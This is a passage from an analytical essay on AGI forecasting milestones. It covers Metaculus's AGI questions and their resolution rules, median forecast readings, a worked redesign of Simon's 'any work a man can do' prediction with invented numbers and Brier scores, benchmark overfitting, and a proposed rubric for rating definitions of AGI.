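- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

By January 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the question, Metaculus had stopped describing a pass as AGI, and the title asked about the first "weakly general AI system". The change was sensible because the original text already described the bar as "somewhat lower" than in a related question. But forecasts made under the old title now appear under a more modest one, and readers who compare headlines could mistake the renaming for a change in opinion.

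People disagree about how close the question is to resolving. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by the academic Ethan Mollick, in which machines had passed three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to pass all four. The Turing test claim is also doubtful, because Metaculus's administrators interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, whereas Jones and Bergen recruited students and online participants. Outsiders also can't easily check how many SAT exams a company's model saw in training.

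A 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four tests because it was the only one with an opponent. By Mollick's count, the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* outlasted it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question seemed resolved "in spirit" as early as 2020, thanks to GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57. This is too generous, since they were separate programs and neither could do the other's tasks. Few companies now have a reason to train a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date the question resolves may depend on whether anyone bothers to do it. Conversely, a model trained on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game might satisfy most of the rules without being good at anything else.

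Metaculus opened a harder question in August 2020, about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria, which include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, assembling a detailed model car, and averaging at least 90% on a large set of exam questions. The tests must be ones that "at least some humans" can pass, which is a higher standard than the first question's, based on a typical graduate. Critics still doubt that it is demanding enough. The market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* on the betting site Manifold stood at 76%. That figure deserves little weight because only a handful of people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

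Both questions can resolve by demonstration or by a confident, credible statement from a system's developers that it meets the criteria. Allowing such statements gives companies with a stake in the answer a way to settle the question. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't qualify, because he didn't say that Astra met these criteria. If people dispute the answer to the first question, its author votes together with two experts he chooses. Kurzweil and Kapor's committee is fairer, since each side names a member.

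The table shows the median forecasts at four dates. They can swing considerably in between.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | No reading | September 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between the first and last readings, the forecast date for the harder question moved about 20 months earlier, while the date for the easier one moved more than four months later. If the dates depended only on how capable machines were, they should move in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that forecasters on the easier question are now partly predicting who will run the Atari test and how people will interpret the rules.

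In the October reading, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some of these forecasts may be out of date. But the rules also count a system from the day its developers first describe it, even if judges approve it much later, so forecasters could reasonably think that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had yet confirmed it.

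### Rewriting Simon's forecast

Simon's prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" can be rewritten as a better question. If the twenty years start at the end of 2026, the deadline is 31 December 2046. This example has a strict version and a loose one, and its numbers are invented.

**A milestone should state its target.** As in Simon's original forecast, the target here is what machines can do, whether or not firms use them. In both versions, a collection of specialised machines can meet the target.

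**A good milestone uses several proxies.** One proxy is a set of separate work tasks, another is a series of month-long trials in real workplaces, and machines have to pass both. Separate tasks are easy to compare but don't test whether a machine notices what needs doing. The workplace trials do test this, but their results depend more on luck.

**A milestone needs fixed tasks and weights.** A lottery draws 200 tasks, including manual ones, from a list of 2026 occupations. An occupation's chance of selection depends on the hours people worked in it that year, so later changes in the economy can't alter the standard. The strict version requires machines to pass all 200 tasks, and the loose version requires 160. The strict version is harsh if machines get only one attempt at each task. Machines that succeeded 99% of the time at every task would have a 13% chance of passing all 200. If they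 had three attempts at each task and needed two successes, their chance would be 94%.

**A milestone should specify the level of human skill it compares against.** Simon did not. The strict version uses the median experienced worker in each occupation, and the loose version uses a newly qualified one. Real workers should take the tests first, because a test can unintentionally fail competent humans nearly half the time, as the random ranking in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet shows.

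**A milestone should specify cost, harness and autonomy.** Simon's word "technologically" suggests ignoring cost, but nobody can prove that machines would fail with an unlimited budget. Both versions therefore allow up to $1 million a task. Developers may use any general-purpose harness but must submit it before they see the tasks, and a machine's thinking time counts as time used. The strict version allows no human help, while the loose version allows one hour of human correction in every forty.

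**A milestone should name its judges and its test date.** Workers from each occupation grade the results, where possible without knowing whether a person or a machine did the work. Optimists choose one member of a disputes panel, sceptics choose another, and those two choose a third. The panel must run the tests in 2046 even if no developer asks, so that the question doesn't stay open for lack of interest.

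**It helps to say beforehand what a pass would show.** Passing the strict version would be strong evidence that machines could do the work of 2026, but not that they were cheaper than people or could do jobs invented later. Failing one task in 200 wouldn't show that they were far from the target. This is harder to write down than it sounds. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster says she decided that AI had clearly refuted her prediction about papers in top mathematics journals, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

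**The panel should publish every change with the reason for it and the old and new results.** Suppose machines pass 158 of the 200 tasks, two short of the loose standard of 80%. The panel then finds that ten tasks were faulty, and the machines had passed only two of those. On the corrected list they pass 156 of 190, or 82%, which meets the standard. From the published record, readers can see that the correction reversed the verdict and judge whether it was fair.

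### From the proxy to the target

A forecast of either version is a forecast about a test. To estimate the chance that machines can really do any work, we also need to know how reliable the test is, both when machines pass it and when they fail:

chance of target = (chance of a pass × chance of target given a pass) + (chance of a failure × chance of target given a failure)

Suppose a forecaster named Ines gives machines a 60% chance of passing the loose version. She thinks there is a 25% chance that they can really do any work if they pass, and a 3% chance if they fail. She gives them only a 10% chance of passing the strict version. If they pass it, she puts the chance that they can really do any work at 90%. If they fail, she puts it at 8%, since a capable group of machines could fail because of a single bad task.

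| Version | Contribution from a pass | Contribution from a failure | Chance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% | 0.40 × 0.03 = 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Strict | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% | 16.2% |

Ines's forecasts of 60% and 10% reflect the same opinion about the target. A journalist who quoted the first in January and the second in June could wrongly report that her confidence had collapsed.

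By the same estimates, the loose version gives many false alarms. If machines can't do all the work a person can, Ines thinks they still have a 54% chance of passing it, compared with about 1% for the strict version. But the strict version misses many real successes. If machines can do all that work, she expects them to pass it 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the loose version.

The choice of version can also determine which forecaster scores better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose another forecaster, Paul, gives the loose version a 90% chance and the strict version 50%, and in 2046 machines pass the loose version but fail the strict one.

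| Forecaster | Loose version, passed | Strict version, failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.085 |
| Paul | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25 | 0.13 |

Paul did better on the loose version and Ines on the strict one. If they had argued only about "Simon's prediction", each could now claim to have won by choosing a version after seeing the result. Ines has the better average, but it covers only two closely related outcomes, so it is weak evidence of who would do better next time.

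### Training to the test

One objection to fixed criteria is that developers know exactly what to optimise. Companies can train on SAT questions or a particular game, and a high score may then reveal little about the ability the test was meant to measure. Forecasters can exploit the wording too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets and Metaculus keep catching out their users by "gaming resolution criteria". Even a test that nobody games may omit what turns out to matter most. The first Metaculus question, written in 2020, used an Atari game, and hardly anyone then could have known which abilities people would care about in 2026.

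Hidden tasks solve much of the first problem. In the Simon example, the panel could draw 400 tasks by lottery and publish half of them for practice. If machines passed 90% of the public tasks and 60% of the hidden ones, the 30-point gap would roughly measure how much practice had inflated the public score. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for faults, and experts missed many faults in FrontierMath. The panel should therefore publish the hidden tasks after its verdict and draw new ones for any later test. It should also run some of the same machines on both sets so that people can compare the results.

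Using several measures also helps, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose a machine that lacks the ability being tested has a 30% chance of passing each of three tests. Its chance of passing all three is only 2.7% if the tests fail independently, but still 30% if the same trick works on all of them. The measures should therefore differ in kind, which is why the Simon example combines short tasks with work in real firms.

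Neither remedy guarantees that the criteria include everything important. Marcus and Brundage give their judges discretion, so the judges can reject a hollow success but can also add requirements that weren't in the text. Kurzweil and Kapor's mechanical rules prevent such additions but risk rewarding a trick. A reasonable compromise is to let fixed rules decide the forecast and have the judges publish a separate opinion on whether machines have reached the target. If that opinion differs from the result, people learn that the rules were a poor proxy for the target, and nobody has to change the result.

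### A proposal for judging claims of AGI

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for assessing a definition of AGI before anyone uses it to announce success. The procedure rates the definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it specifies a reproducible test, requires breadth, defines the role of autonomy, identifies the standard of comparison, and keeps results comparable over time. The table gives the ratings for four published definitions and for a typical claim that AI beats people at chosen tasks.

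| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, with ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

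None of the five is rated high for stability. ARC Prize, for example, replaced the first version of ARC-AGI with the second openly and for good reasons, but people can't directly compare scores on the two. Even an honest revision can interrupt the record of progress, so the last step in the Simon example calls for both results.

Aguilera Briones's audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies success, who can check or appeal the decision, and who may revise the rules. It is separate from the ratings because a company's interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong. The audit is already useful for Metaculus's first question, where it would show that the question's author chooses both of the experts who vote with him. Aguilera Briones also wants governments that adopt foreign definitions to be able to contest them, which requires competent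 analysts but no large computing industry.

A more serious limitation is that the ratings measure whether a definition can settle an argument. Aguilera Briones says that a low rating doesn't mean the definition misdescribes intelligence. A useless definition could also be rated high on all five criteria. Suppose someone defined AGI as beating the median adult at ten fixed trivia quizzes, each on a different subject, declared that autonomy wasn't required, and kept careful records of every revision. That definition could get high ratings throughout. The procedure therefore needs to be combined with an estimate like Ines's of how often machines that pass would have the target ability.

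Different people might also give different ratings. One rater could score Kurzweil and Kapor's rules high for breadth because judges can ask about anything, while another could score them lower because the rules require no particular subjects. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether raters agree. It would be easy to have several people independently rate the same ten definitions, including some that Aguilera Briones didn't choose.
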